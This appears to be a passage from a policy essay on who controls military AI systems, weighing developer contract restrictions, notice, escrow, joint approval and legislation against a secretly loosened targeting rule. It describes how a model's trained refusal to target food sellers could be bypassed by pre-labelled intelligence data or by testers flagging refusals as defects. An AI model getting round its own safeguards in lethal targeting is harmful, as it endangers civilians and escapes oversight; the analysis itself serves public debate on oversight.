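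Anthropic's two restrictions would not apply here. The program is not autonomous, because an officer approves every attack, and the targets are not Americans under surveillance. Anthropic also could not see the department's requests, so if a unit added "treat food suppliers as members" to the model's instructions, the company would learn of it only from the department, a contractor or the press.

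The restriction would matter if the department then put the same rule into a drone that chose its own targets. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare whether or not it was lawful, so an OLC opinion could not have made it permissible under the contract. This is the main advantage of writing a restriction in the developer's own words instead of referring to the law. The government could still break the contract without Anthropic's knowledge, or argue that the drone was not autonomous.

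OpenAI's cleared staff would have a better chance of noticing the change, particularly if a filter flagged requests about food sellers. But they might not have access to the opinion, and secrecy rules could prevent them from describing it to the colleagues who make the company's decisions. If OpenAI complained, the department could answer that OLC had found the attacks lawful. Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He also expected at least one competitor to offer the government whatever it wanted.

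A model might refuse to recommend a food seller as a target because of its training, regardless of which contract applied. The department could easily bypass this refusal, even unintentionally. If an intelligence database already labels the sellers "members", the model receives a list of members and has no reason to refuse. Testers might also report a refusal as a defect and ask for a version that doesn't refuse.

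So none of the three arrangements is likely to stop the loosened rule. In two of them, the developer would probably never find out about it, and in the third it might find out but be unable to do much.

### Other ways to divide control

One improvement would be for developers and the department to notify each other of changes. Trump's June 2026 memorandum already covers material changes by developers. They could report these by sending each new version with a list of test cases that it answers differently from the old one. The department would tell the developer when a new legal interpretation changed what the system recommends. It could notify two or three people at the company with the right clearances and describe the effect, such as "food suppliers now count as members", without revealing the legal opinion or any target.

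The department would worry about leaks, and about a company using the notice as leverage in its next negotiation. Those are fair objections, but OpenAI's cleared staff are already supposed to be involved in operating its models. Notice would also be useful only if the recipients could object to someone outside the chain of command. The contract could let them send objections to the department's inspector general and the congressional armed services committees, and protect the company from losing work for objecting.

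Escrow would address the government's fear of losing access to a model during combat. A third party would hold a complete copy of each approved version, including its weights, filters and test results, along with a hash that identifies it. If the developer went bankrupt or withdrew its service, the third party would release the copy for a limited period, perhaps 12 months, while the department found a replacement.

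Katsas's objection would still apply, because a frozen model soon falls behind newer ones. A copy of the weights is also a tempting target for spies. The developer would give up its power to withdraw, so it would reasonably insist that its usage restrictions remain in force while the department used the copy. Escrow would secure the department's supply of the model but would not protect against a loosened rule, because the department could change the instructions around the model.

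Under joint approval, neither side could change certain parts of the system alone. The developer would need the department's consent to install a new model, and the department would need the developer's consent to remove a filter or retrain the model for a new kind of target. Hegseth would probably call this a veto over the military. To address that objection, the parties could limit the developer's vote to whether the model performs a task reliably enough, while government lawyers decide whether the task is lawful. The developer would vote only on changes to the system, not on individual attacks, so no officer would need a company's approval during combat.

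Under that division, Anthropic could have withheld approval for autonomous weapons until Claude passed an agreed test. It could not have blocked surveillance that it considered lawful but wrong, though it could still have declined the contract. Joint approval would offer less protection against a secret legal opinion than it seems to, because a model can be very reliable at recommending food sellers as targets. A developer that depends on the department for much of its income is also not independent, so it should not replace approvers from elsewhere in the government.

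A contract binds only the parties who signed it, so if one developer insists on a limit, the department can turn to a competitor. Legislation could prevent this because it would apply to every supplier. Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts need to answer the questions about surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight, because procurement law was not designed to do so.

Congress could start by amending the 2018 supply-chain law so that "manipulate" covers only covert or deceptive acts, as Henderson read it. The department could still refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, but it could not label that company a security risk for stating them openly. Congress could also require every military AI contract that refers to the law to name the published interpretations it relies on. If OLC secretly adopted a different interpretation, the department would have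 to renegotiate the contract before using the model under that interpretation, so the developer would at least know that something had changed.
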